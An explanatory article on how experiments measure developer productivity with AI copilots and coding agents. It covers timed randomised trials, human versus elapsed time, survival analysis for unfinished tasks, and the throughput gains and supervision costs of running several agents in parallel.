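# Measuring developer productivity with AI tools: what task completion time leaves out

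## How experiments time programmers with and without AI

Developer productivity is the amount of useful software that a programmer or team produces in a given amount of working time. Useful software has no natural unit, so researchers studying AI tools often use a narrower measure, time to completion, which is how long a programmer takes to finish one set task. They give two groups the same task, allow only one group to use AI, and compare the average times. They commonly report the difference as an effect on productivity.

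*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result of this kind, that programmers with an AI tool took 55.8% less time to write a small web server than those without one. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, uses that figure as the reference point for the early evidence and reports that every later study of a broader population has found a smaller reduction.

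### The tools and the work around them

The early trials tested copilots, which are AI tools that suggest code or answer questions while the developer stays in charge of each step. A copilot may complete a half-typed line or explain an error message in a chat window. A coding agent takes one instruction and then edits files, runs code and revises its work over many steps. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *Code with Me or for Me?* They liken a copilot to a partner in pair programming, where two people share one piece of work, and an agent to a fellow engineer.

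Writing code is one stage of the software development lifecycle, which runs from planning and design through implementation, testing, review and release to maintenance. TechTarget's *What is the software development lifecycle (SDLC)?* also includes retiring and replacing the program. Review usually happens through a pull request, a developer's proposal to change the project's code. A colleague reads and tests the change, may ask for corrections, and then merges it. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists catching bugs before they reach the main version of the code as one reason for this step.

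### From choosing a task to comparing times

The experimenters begin with a pre-defined task, whose goal and scope they fix before any participant starts and before anyone knows who will have AI. The task has to fit into a session of an hour or two, all participants have to understand it in the same way, and the experimenters need a way to tell when a participant has finished.

Experimenters then assign AI access at random, which makes the study a randomised controlled trial. If participants chose for themselves, the AI group might include more enthusiasts, or more people who were struggling and wanted help, and experimenters couldn't separate the tool's effect from those differences. Experimenters can randomise by person, so that each participant works only with AI or only without it. They can also randomise by task, so that the same developer does some tasks with AI and others without.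 Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR used this second design in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

Then the clock starts, ideally at an event that a computer can log, such as the moment when a participant opens a copy of the starter code. It stops when the work passes a check. The usual check is a set of automated tests, small programs that run the participant's code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. At the end the experimenters average the times in each group. Becker and colleagues express the comparison as a percentage change in time:

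S = (mean time with AI ÷ mean time without AI) − 1

If the average times are 30 minutes with AI and 60 minutes without, S is 30/60 − 1, or −50%. A value of 0% means no difference, and +100% means the work took twice as long with AI.

A percentage change in time differs from the corresponding change in speed. Speed is tasks per hour, the inverse of hours per task, so AI multiplies speed by 1 ÷ (1 + S). When the programmer's time falls from 60 minutes to 30, a 50% drop, speed rises from one task an hour to two, a 100% increase. The two percentages are close in size only when the effect is small.

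| Change in time (S) | A 60-minute task now takes | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| +25% | 75 minutes | 0.8 times |
| −20% | 48 minutes | 1.25 times |
| −50% | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| −75% | 15 minutes | 4 times |
| −90% | 6 minutes | 10 times |

Researchers don't always distinguish a change in time from a change in rate. Becker and colleagues call a negative S a "speedup" but concede in a footnote that the word properly refers to rates. Peng and colleagues describe their 55.8% cut in time as a 55.8% increase in productivity, although by their own averages tasks per hour rose by 126%.

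The formula also requires a finishing time for every developer, but some may not finish within a time limit. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small industrial study, still used timed tasks, though the tools had changed since the first such experiments. On the first of its two test days, developers with a coding agent finished only 3 of 12 tasks within the limit. On one task with a 60-minute limit, the two developers without AI finished in 38 and 42 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time. S for that task is therefore at least +50%, but its exact value is unknown.

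### The web server trial of 2022

Peng and colleagues ran their experiment from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. They advertised a job on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and 95 programmers accepted. Most of these were aged 25 to 34 and came from India and Pakistan, with six years of coding experience on average. Chance put 45 of them in the group with Copilot, which at that time suggested lines and whole functions as the programmer typed, and 50 in the control group. The control group could still search the web and consult Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video. (Five of its members never completed the sign-up and started without the tool.)

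The task was to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The server had to read a request as a string of text and return the reply as another string, with the right status code if the file was missing or the request was invalid. Unlike a real web server, it did not have to communicate over a network. The starter code came with twelve tests, which participants could read but not change. Completion time ran from when a participant's copy of the code was created to the first submission that passed all twelve tests.

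Participants who finished within 30 minutes earned $160, and the payment fell in steps to $20 for those who took more than 150 minutes. Becker and colleagues later paid developers by the hour, partly because they thought a speed bonus could lead developers to lower their standards.

Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the survey that followed. They took an average of 71.17 minutes with Copilot and 160.89 minutes without, which gives S = −55.8%. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, which means working from about 1.3 to about 9 times as fast. Four people, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes, but the result held when Peng and colleagues excluded them.

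The other findings are weaker. The success rate was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the confidence interval ran from −11 to +25 points, so it is unclear whether the tool helped more people finish. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but that estimate fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

The trial is good evidence that the 2022 version of Copilot saved its participants a lot of time on their task, writing a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues argue that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the AI model was trained on, which would make the tool look more helpful than it usually is.

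### The Google trial of 2024

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from the web server task and looked for one closer to the everyday work of Google's engineers. In June and July 2024 they recruited 96 full-time engineers who had been at the company for at least a year and were proficient in C++. Half worked with three AI copilot features in Google's internal code editor, and half switched them off. One feature completed code as the engineer typed, one adjusted pasted code to its new surroundings, and one edited selected code in response to a typed request. All participants had the same training in the features before being randomly assigned, so the two groups were equally prepared.

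The participants received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to turn it into a service that logged messages from a fictitious product to Google's storage system. They had to search unfamiliar code, write new code, update build and test files, and run the tests. The task was complete when all the tests passed. Eight engineers had tried it beforehand, and the researchers expected it to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours. Paradis and colleagues measured the time that participants spent in the editor and in related tools for searching and debugging code, whereas Peng measured all the time from the first timestamp to the last.

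Of the 96 engineers, 93 finished. The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and those without averaged 114, a difference of 16%. The headline figure of about 21% comes from a model that adjusts for differences between the engineers and uses the logarithm of time, a common choice when a few sessions run very long. The model estimates a coefficient for AI access, β, and S is exp(β) − 1. Here β was −0.24, so S was about −0.21, or 21% less time. The 95% interval for β runs from −0.51 to 0.03, which corresponds to a range from 40% less time to 3% more. The adjusted result was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

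The AI group's time saving was statistically significant before the adjustment for differences between developers (p = 0.038), but not after it. Random assignment can leave groups of this size unbalanced. Engineers who reported coding for five or more hours a day were 32% faster at the task, with the other factors in the model held constant, and by chance they made up 44% of the AI group but 28% of the control group. Some of the AI group's lead was probably due to this imbalance rather than the tool. A version of the model that ignored differences between developers put the saving at 26%. The trial makes a moderate saving likely but does not establish one, and the size of any saving remains very uncertain.

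Paradis and colleagues think their estimate was so far below Peng's mainly because they studied Google employees and Peng studied freelancers. That may be right, but the tasks and tools also differed, and two trials are not enough to tell which of the three differences mattered most. They also note that their 21% reduction in task time agrees with a field study by Cui and colleagues, which found that developers with Copilot completed 26% more pull requests. Taking 21% less time per task means completing 27% more tasks per hour, so the two results are arithmetically closer than they look.

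In both trials, the toolmakers were testing their own products, which could bias the results. The Copilot study had four authors, three of whom worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their study at Google.

Both results also come from older tools, which completed lines and functions for a person at a keyboard. Epoch AI, a research group, has since examined the changes that engineers merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It found a small but growing share of days on which a single contributor produced work that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. A session of an hour or two is too short to measure an effect of that kind.

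### What the design secures

*The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering* (2019) gives the standard definitions of three terms that help separate the strengths of these experiments from their weaknesses. Internal validity is whether the tool, rather than something else, caused the difference. External validity is whether the result holds outside the people, tasks and setting of the study. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to, which here means whether minutes on a task capture productivity.

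Timed trials are strongest at showing whether AI caused a difference in completion time. Random assignment means that the groups differ only by chance and by whether they use the tool, and the confidence interval gives some idea of how large a difference chance could have produced. But these trials need participants who will accept being assigned to work either with or without AI, and METR (2026) reports that more developers now decline to take part because they do not want to work without it.

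Giving everyone the same task also helps. In everyday work, developers might use AI only for easy jobs or only for hard ones, and a comparison of completion times would then reflect the difficulty of the jobs rather than the effect of AI. Having everyone build the same web server rules out that explanation.

Experiments also fix the outcome in advance, for example as twelve tests the code must pass, so the goal is the same with or without AI. Studies of ordinary work often count lines of code or pull requests instead, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise these counts without any more work getting done. Code can become wordier while doing the same thing, and a developer can split one change into two pull requests.

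These strengths involve trade-offs. Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues (2026) note in *Adapt the Object to the Subject* that one experiment usually cannot maximise every kind of validity, so its designers have to set priorities. They illustrate this with two studies of software requirements, the written statements of what a program must do. In one, students reviewed requirements that were new to them, and passive-voice sentences greatly affected the work they did next. In the other, practitioners at a company dealt with requirements from their own work, and the passive voice was practically harmless because they knew the subject well enough to fill in what the sentences left out. A timed programming task usually involves unfamiliar material too, and Paradis and colleagues note that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution.

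The two trials don't settle how well completion time measures productivity. In both, the task ended once the code passed the tests, and neither team examined whether AI changed the quality of the code.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge three things that their experiment left out. In April and May 2025, they had 20 students each spend 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with a coding agent named OpenHands. In real software development, they write, a single task may take several days. Developers may also complete other tasks while they wait for the AI to respond. The participants had only one task to work on, so Chen and colleagues accept that their measurement of time may be unrepresentative. The study also could not fully capture planning, because the researchers had defined the tasks in advance.

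## What the clock counts: human effort, waiting and failed attempts

A programmer using a copilot is busy for nearly the whole task, so one measure of time is enough. A coding agent may work for ten minutes after a single instruction, so researchers have to decide which minutes to count. Active human time is the minutes a person spends instructing, reading, checking and editing. Agent running time is the minutes the agent spends reading files, changing them and running code. Elapsed time is clock time from start to finish, including any waiting. It equals the sum of the other two if the person does nothing on the task while the agent runs, and is shorter than the sum if the person reads the agent's changes as they appear.

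How researchers measure time can determine whether a tool appears to save any. When Chen and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot with the agent OpenHands in 2025, the agent halved the time by one measure and saved none by another.

### Copilot against OpenHands

The 20 participants were students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Of these, 60% reported three to five years of professional programming. They worked in two 40-minute sessions and were randomly assigned to start with either Copilot or OpenHands, an open-source agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

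Chen and colleagues prepared six tasks of three types. Two were bug fixes in existing Python packages, including one for a file reader that crashed on lower-case commands. Two were new features for the plotting library matplotlib, such as a function that switches any chart to dark mode. The last two involved collecting and analysing data from the web, such as at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii. Each participant did the same type of task with both tools. For the bug fixes and data tasks, the researchers picked problems that OpenHands had failed to solve on its own, so that a person would have something to contribute.

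Participants produced a correct solution in 25% of attempts with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands (p = 0.02). The difference is 35 percentage points, which the paper incorrectly describes as a 35% increase. With 20 attempts per tool, the percentages imply about 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands, or 2.4 times as many.

The researchers then looked only at correct solutions, which took an average of 25.1 minutes of the user's time with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands (p = 0.01). When they added the time the agent spent working, the OpenHands average rose to 27.9 minutes. The agent's effect as a percentage change in time, S, is therefore −50% if only the user's time is counted and +11% if the agent's time is included.

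The two tools had different clocks. For Copilot, Chen and colleagues counted everything from start to end, on the grounds that a copilot needs its user constantly. For OpenHands, they counted only the gaps between the agent's bursts of work:

human time = sum over the user's messages of (time of the agent's next action − time of its previous action)

Suppose the agent stops at 10:12, the participant reads the changes and writes a new request, and the agent starts again at 10:16 and works until 10:24. The clock counts the participant's four minutes but not the agent's eight.

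Subtracting waiting time only for the agent is reasonable, since a copilot usually answers quickly and leaves little waiting to subtract, but it is slightly unfair to Copilot. One participant needed about eight minutes to set up the programming environment in the Copilot session, and any of that time spent watching packages install counted as human effort. When OpenHands did the same setup, its running time was not counted as human effort. The formula also misses anything a participant read while the agent was running. Taken literally, it leaves out the time spent writing the first instruction, which has no earlier agent action to measure from, and any checking after the agent's last action. But it overcounts effort when a participant takes a break between two messages. On balance, the true saving in human time was probably less than half, though the published figures don't show how much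 less.

The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of 6.2 minutes for Copilot and 2.8 for the agent. Combining these in the simplest way gives a standard error of about 6.8 minutes for the 12.6-minute difference, which is weaker evidence than p = 0.01 suggests. The reported p-value may come from a model that also adjusts for which problem each person had. The agent was 2.8 minutes slower in elapsed time, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the two totals comparable.

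Participants reported significantly less mental load with the agent, but they gave mixed answers on whether it let them finish tasks faster, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). One participant wrote about the waits, "im just kind of sitting there".

### Labour cost and delivery date

Active human time is the right measure of a task's wage cost if the developer does other useful work while the agent runs. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, the average correct solution cost $25.10 with Copilot and $12.50 with OpenHands. If the developer watches the agent instead, the OpenHands cost rises to $27.90, because the employer pays for all 27.9 minutes. Estimating how many extra tasks a developer could finish during the waits requires a separate calculation.

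Elapsed time is the right measure when the delivery date matters. If a shop's website is down, customers wait while the agent works, not just while the developer does. Based on these figures, using the agent would not have fixed the site any sooner, at least for a problem the developer could also have solved with Copilot.

Agent running time on its own mostly matters for planning, because developers can use it to judge how long they can work on something else. It also uses up part of any time limit. In the successful OpenHands sessions, the agent was working for about 15 of the 28 minutes, so a participant who had 40 minutes with the agent had considerably less than that to read, think and give instructions.

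A fall in active human time can also come from checking less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models a worker who looks for defects in AI output and stops when further checking is no longer worth the time. Let κ be the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, and suppose the worker believes the AI's error rate to be m times lower than it really is. The worker then stops checking too soon and loses, on balance,

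κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes.

The ln m term is the time saved by stopping early, and the m − 1 term is the extra time lost to defects that get through. If κ is 10 minutes and the worker thinks the AI is twice as reliable as it is (m = 2), the measured task time falls by 6.9 minutes. The missed defects later take 10 minutes, which go uncounted because timing stops at the end of the task, so the worker loses 3.1 minutes overall.

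Over-trust of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole result for OpenHands, because Chen and colleagues graded the code and timed only correct solutions. But 55% of their participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's (p = 0.07). If that difference is real, developers may take longer to change the agent's code later, which would offset some of the time saved.

### Timing only the successes

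The 25.1 and 12.5 minutes are averages over about 5 and 12 solutions, and they don't cover the same people or tasks. Participants solved the two web data tasks only when they had the agent, so the OpenHands average includes a kind of work that the Copilot average doesn't.

Task completion time can mislead. In an invented example, one developer attempts three tasks without AI and an equally skilled developer attempts the same tasks with AI, each with a limit of 60 minutes per task.

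| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Medium | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Hard | not finished in 60 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Average of finished tasks | 25 minutes | 32 minutes |

The developer with AI was faster on every task and finished one more. But the average time for finished tasks was 28% higher with AI, because only that average included the hard task. On the two tasks both developers finished, AI cut the average from 25 minutes to 20.

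The bias can also make a tool look better than it is. If a tool leads slow workers to give up, their times are left out and the average for successful attempts falls. And if an agent solves some hard tasks with almost no help, those tasks may take very few human minutes, which would lower the average active time even if the agent saved no time on tasks people could already do. The direction of the error in Chen and colleagues' results is unknown.

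One remedy is to divide the total time of all attempts, including failures, by the number of correct solutions. The researchers did not publish the times of failed attempts, but assuming each used its full 40 minutes gives a rough estimate. The five Copilot successes took about 126 minutes in total and the fifteen failures would add 600, which makes about 145 minutes per correct solution. For OpenHands, with twelve successes and eight failures, the same calculation gives about 55 minutes.

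| What the average covers | Copilot | OpenHands | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time, correct solutions only | 25.1 min | 12.5 min | −50% |
| Elapsed time, correct solutions only | 25.1 min | 27.9 min | +11% |
| Elapsed time of all attempts, per correct solution (failures set at 40 min) | 145 min | 55 min | −62% |

The assumption behind the last row may not hold, since some participants could have submitted wrong code early. If failures took only as long as successes, the figures would be 100 and 47 minutes, still a drop of more than half. By elapsed time, the agent is slightly slower when failed attempts are excluded and much faster when they are included. Counting this way gives failed attempts no value, which understates their value if a half-finished solution helps the next person.

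Studies commonly time only successful attempts. The 2022 web server trial also averaged times only for people who finished. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) is more open about the problem. The study randomly assigned 50 product designers and 50 product managers to edit a social media app with or without Figma Make, a tool that changes designs in response to typed requests. All four authors work for Figma, which makes the tool. On the hardest of three tasks, the tool raised the completion rate by about 20 percentage points overall and by 38 points among product managers. Among people who completed that task, those with the tool took 32% less time.

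The 32% figure comes from comparing two groups that were selected differently. If the product managers who finished only because they had the tool were slower than average, the tool saved more than 32% of the time. Stewart and colleagues list this first among their limitations and advise reading the times together with the completion rates.

Sometimes too few developers finish a task to compare completion times. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), developers had 25 minutes for a programming task with several parts. Only 8 of 39 solved every part of the Python version, and 2 of 37 solved every part of the Java version. All ten had AI, so the study has no full completion times for developers without it. But 62 developers had AI and only 14 did not, which makes it less surprising that no one in the smaller group solved every part. The completion rate for each individual part was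 higher with AI.

### Time limits and unfinished tasks

If a developer is still working when a 60-minute session ends, statisticians call that person's completion time right-censored. Excluding such times removes the slowest developers from the data, and recording them as 60 minutes makes those developers look faster than they are.

Some researchers substitute an arbitrary time when a task has no completion time. *Eye* (2021), a study of a debugging tool for computing students, gave some subjects a default time longer than that of any successful subject. This keeps slow people in the data, but the average then depends on the default chosen. In the three-task example above, the time saving from AI is 14% with a default of 61 minutes for the unfinished task and 44% with a default of 120 minutes.

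Survival analysis avoids inventing a time. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial, and the same mathematics works for tasks that are still unfinished. The basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, an estimate of the share of tasks still unfinished at each moment:

U(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all finishing times up to t

Here d is the number of people who finish at a given moment and n is the number still working just before that moment. Suppose five developers start a task with a 60-minute limit. Three finish, after 20, 30 and 50 minutes. One loses their internet connection after 25 minutes, and one is still working at 60.

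At 20 minutes, one of the five people finishes, so U is 4/5, or 0.80. At 30 minutes, only three people are still working and one finishes, so U falls to 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53. At 50 minutes, one of the remaining two finishes, and U falls to 0.27. The estimated median finishing time is 50 minutes, when U first falls below one half, while the three people who finished took 33 minutes on average.

The calculation assumes that people who leave early would have done about as well as those who stayed. That is reasonable when someone's connection breaks, but wrong when they quit because they are stuck. The assumption also fits poorly when a developer submits faulty code after 15 minutes and stops working on the task. Researchers can count both the stuck developers and those who submitted faulty code as unfinished at the full time limit, which at least avoids treating their failures as chance interruptions.

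Researchers can compare two groups with a log-rank test, which checks whether one group finishes earlier than it would if both groups had the same chance of finishing at each moment. Cox regression also estimates the size of the difference, as a hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, among people still working at any moment, those with the tool are twice as likely to finish in the next instant, but it does not mean that they take half the time.

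*Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025) used all three methods in a study of 18 people looking for faults in statistical programs, with 30 minutes per task. Some participants never found a fault, and survival analysis kept them in the comparison. The estimated chance of finding a first issue within five minutes was 83.3% with the researchers' debugging tool and 5.6% without it. The pooled hazard ratio was 30, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 134. The interval is wide because few people found anything without the tool, and the researchers urge care with the results. Everyone did their first task without the tool and the next two with it, so practice may account for part of the difference.

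A single hazard ratio would describe the effect of coding agents poorly, because Cox regression in its usual form assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout the task. With an agent, perhaps nobody finishes during the first ten minutes while it runs, and then many people finish at once. In that case, the two Kaplan–Meier curves are more informative than any single number.

For a small study, reporting the success counts beside the times may be enough. *SkillLens* (2026) tested a system that helps people diagnose and repair the instructions given to AI agents. Nine of the ten participants in each group finished, averaging 24.7 minutes with the system and 32.2 without. The paper reports the counts first and warns that the time comparison leaves out the two unfinished tasks and does not establish a statistically significant difference. Equal completion rates reduce the risk of the bias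 that affects the OpenHands comparison, although the nine finishers in one group could still differ from the nine in the other.

### Recorded and self-reported time

All of these methods need accurate times. Chen and colleagues let participants work unsupervised, whenever they liked, and asked them to set their own 40-minute timers. Participants recorded their screens while using Copilot, whereas the OpenHands platform logged each message and action automatically. A video may show that someone has stopped working, but a gap in a message log could be either thinking time or a phone call. Participants received a $35 gift card for their effort, and the instructions listed spending the full allotted time as an example of effort, so the pay gave them no reason to hurry.

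Times that people reconstruct from memory are even less precise. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of whether AI assistance affects how easily other developers can later change the code, collected 72 completion times for one task. Most were under 5 hours. The longest was 13 hours, an estimate based on the account of one participant, who reported spending 12 to 16 hours studying the software, 2 to 4 hours getting the acceptance test to pass and 8 to 12 hours improving the code. The midpoints of the last two ranges add up to 13 hours, so the estimate apparently leaves out the studying. Depending on what counts as part of the task, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 32 hours. The researchers note that 13 hours may be too low.

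Automatic recording avoids errors of memory, but researchers still have to choose when to start and stop timing and which activities to count. At Google, Paradis and colleagues started timing when an engineer created a workspace for the study and stopped at the last recorded action in the code editor. Nearly all the engineers finished, so unfinished tasks could have distorted the averages only slightly. Stewart and colleagues had a moderator start a timer and stop it after checking that the design matched a reference picture, and they compared the displayed times with a separate log. Their times therefore included the moderator's check and the minutes participants lost when Figma Make failed to produce an editable design.

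Unlike these records, labelled screen recordings can directly separate working from waiting. Becker and colleagues used such recordings to divide sessions into activities such as prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and sitting idle.

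## Parallel work while an agent runs

While an agent works, the developer can watch, rest or start something else. Once developers start a second task before finishing the first, time per task no longer measures how much work they get done.

### The hour that counts twice

Suppose a developer has two tasks, A and B. Each needs 45 minutes of the developer's attention and 30 minutes of agent running time, alternating in 15-minute turns.

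| Time | Who is working on A | Who is working on B |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:15 | developer | nobody yet |
| 9:15–9:30 | agent | developer |
| 9:30–9:45 | developer | agent |
| 9:45–10:00 | agent | developer |
| 10:00–10:15 | developer | agent |
| 10:15–10:30 | finished | developer |

The developer finishes both tasks in 90 minutes. But a log of start and finish times shows 75 minutes for A and 75 for B, a total of 150, because both entries include the hour from 9:15 to 10:15.

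If two tasks would take 60 minutes each without AI, and a developer using AI spends 75 minutes on each but overlaps them and finishes both in 90 minutes, AI has cut the total time by 25%, from 120 minutes to 90. But the percentage change in time per task, S, is 75/60 − 1, or +25%, which makes AI look as if it slowed the developer down.

Little's law, a theorem about queues, shows what the log leaves out:

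tasks finished per minute = average number of tasks in progress ÷ average elapsed minutes per task

A developer who does one task at a time always has one in progress, so throughput is the inverse of the time per task, and the early trials could measure time alone. In the example, the average number of tasks in progress is 150/90, or 1.67, and dividing that by 75 minutes per task gives a rate of one task every 45 minutes. Experimenters can't work out that rate from task times alone.

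METR ran into this problem in an experiment it began in August 2025, in which developers recorded the time they spent on each task with or without AI. Some found this hard to do with agents because they often worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. Logging the whole period from start to finish would have made AI look slower than it was. Logging only active human time avoids the double counting (it gives 45 minutes for each task in the example), but developers then have to remember which minutes went to which task.

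### How much interleaving can add

A simple model shows how much a developer could gain by working on other tasks while an agent runs. Suppose each task needs h minutes of human attention and a minutes of agent time. A developer who waits for the agent finishes one task every h + a minutes, so throughput is 1/(h + a) tasks per minute. If another task is always ready, the developer is never idle and throughput approaches 1/h, however long the agents take. This requires about (h + a)/h tasks in progress at once.

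Chen and colleagues' averages for correct solutions with OpenHands give h = 12.5 minutes and a = 15.4 minutes. A developer working on one task at a time finishes 60/27.9 = 2.15 tasks an hour, slightly fewer than the 2.39 with Copilot. Interleaving tasks raises the limit to 60/12.5 = 4.8 an hour. Reaching that limit requires 27.9/12.5 = 2.2 tasks in progress, or two or three in practice.

| Way of working | Tasks per hour | Elapsed minutes per task |
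|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.39 | 25.1 |
| One agent | 2.15 | 27.9 |
| Two agents | 4.30 | 27.9 |
| Three agents | 4.80 | 37.5 |
| Four agents | 4.80 | 50.0 |

The figures assume that the turns fit together perfectly. In practice, both agents will sometimes need the developer at once, and sometimes neither will, so running two would yield somewhat less than 4.3 tasks an hour.

With four agents, each task takes twice as long as with Copilot, but the developer finishes twice as many tasks. The agents spend the extra time waiting for the developer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 35,037 sessions of coding agents in everyday use and finds that sessions often paused, for instance until a person approved a step or sent a new instruction. The pauses lasted from seconds to hours, sometimes overnight.

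In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich called the ratio (h + a)/h fan-out and used it to estimate how many robots one person can operate at once. They also noted that slowing a robot down raises its fan-out without getting any more done, because the operator can leave a slow robot alone for longer. For the same reason, the number of agents a developer runs is a poor measure of productivity. If the agent took twice as long, at 30.8 minutes per task, the developer could keep 3.5 tasks going rather than 2.2 but would still finish no more than 4.8 an hour.

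### The cost of switching

Switching between tasks also takes time, because the developer has to notice that an agent has stopped, recall the task and reread its context. If this adds s minutes of attention to each task, the limit falls from 1/h to 1/(h + s).

| Switching cost per task (s) | Most tasks per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 4.80 |
| 2 minutes | 4.14 |
| 5 minutes | 3.43 |
| 10 minutes | 2.67 |
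| 12.6 minutes | 2.39, the same as with Copilot |
| 15.4 minutes | 2.15, the same as watching one agent |

The gain over Copilot is gone if getting back into a task takes a developer a total of 12.6 minutes. For a developer who returns to each task four times, that is only about three minutes per return.

Above 15.4 minutes, the developer would do better to sit and watch, because switching would take longer than waiting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study, found that developers working on large companies' production software usually gave agents small tasks. One participant estimated that a typical run took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes occurred in prototype work and among advanced users. Switching to another programming task is rarely worthwhile during a one-minute wait, but a 20-minute wait leaves time for real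 work.

All these rates are illustrations, not forecasts. They are based on about a dozen correct solutions by students who were new to agents, using a tool from spring 2025, and they leave out failed attempts. The model also assumes that the tasks are independent, that the next one is always ready to start, and that the developer stays equally attentive all day. 12.5 minutes is probably too low a value of h for interleaved work, because it excludes any reading participants did while OpenHands ran. A developer busy with another task would have to do that reading afterwards.

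Research on robots gives another reason to expect less than the model predicts. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tests the two most common fan-out models against people's actual performance and finds that both overestimate how many robots a person can run. These models use a single figure for the time a robot works alone, whereas the paper separates how long it can work alone from the operator's estimate. It finds that people fall further short of the theoretical limit as the gap between the two grows. A developer who misjudges how long an agent can work alone faces a similar problem, either interrupting other work to check too early or leaving the agent idle by checking too late.

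### What developers do with the wait

Developers fill the time while an agent runs. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked software developers at Microsoft in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. They invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers from across the company, received 355 replies and analysed 331 answers. Three AI models from different companies proposed themes, and two researchers checked these against the answers and fixed a list of codes. The models then applied the codes, and at least two of the three had to agree. One researcher coded 50 answers again without seeing the models' results, and agreement was high (κ = 0.87, where 1 is perfect).

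Developers described doing familiar work faster in 45% of the answers. Another 36.9% were about work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4% were about new work, such as directing agents and building tools for them. In the remaining answers, developers named no specific task.

Developers mention parallel work mostly when discussing familiar work. One leaves low-priority tasks to an agent in the background while working on more important ones, and another hands a task over before a meeting and reviews the results afterwards. A third wrote, "I used to only do one thing at a time", and now works on two or three problems while waiting for AI to respond on each. A fourth thought that tasks might not get done any faster in isolation, "but more work lands in that timeframe". The table of agents above shows the same pattern, with both elapsed time per task and throughput rising.

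These accounts show that some developers work this way but not how much they gain. The question was only about new abilities, so developers had no reason to mention lost time or missed errors. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and those who did may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that people's reports of their own speed can be wrong even about whether they got faster or slower.

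Usage records suggest running many agents at once was still unusual in 2026. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* uses 30 days of records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and counts how many sessions each user had active in the same interval. At their peak, 84% of users had one or two agents running, 11.4% had three and 4.7% had four or more. Jellyfish sells software for tracking engineering teams, so its customers may not be typical. The count also leaves out any work developers did without an agent while waiting, such as writing an email or reviewing a colleague's code.

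In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft, recruited for their experience with parallel AI sessions. The participants estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time running several sessions, 48.6% running one and 6.1% without AI. Running three sessions at once was most common, and most participants had never run more than five. One had also given small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. Participants typically opened another session because they were waiting for an agent to finish.

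With waits like those in the OpenHands experiment, running two agents would give most of the possible gain. Under the model, longer runs would justify more agents than most people use.

### The load of supervision

All 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed said that coordinating and monitoring parallel sessions took effort. Agents stopped to ask a question and waited until someone checked. One developer returned to a session and could not remember what the instructions had been. Another found that when two agents worked on overlapping parts of a project, it took "more time later reconciling all of the differences" than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Eleven of the 14 therefore divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's code.

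Olsen and Goodrich had predicted much of this. They split the effort of dealing with a robot into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. Planning and expression depend little on how many robots there are. But choosing takes longer as the number grows, and so does understanding, because the operator has more situations to keep in mind. Olsen and Goodrich thought the need to regain context was probably the main limit on the number of robots. In the model, this means s can increase with the number of agents, because a third agent can make it harder to return to the first two.

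Long and colleagues then tested whether better support could reduce this load. They built ParallelPilot, a program used alongside a developer's usual tools. It works out which tasks depend on each other, keeps a summary of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers from the company, nearly all fairly new to parallel work, each spent 20 minutes on one small app with the program and 20 minutes on another without it. Each app came with six tickets, or short written requests for a change. Both times, the developers used GitHub Copilot's agents and could open as many sessions as they liked. The researchers varied which condition and which app came first.

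| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
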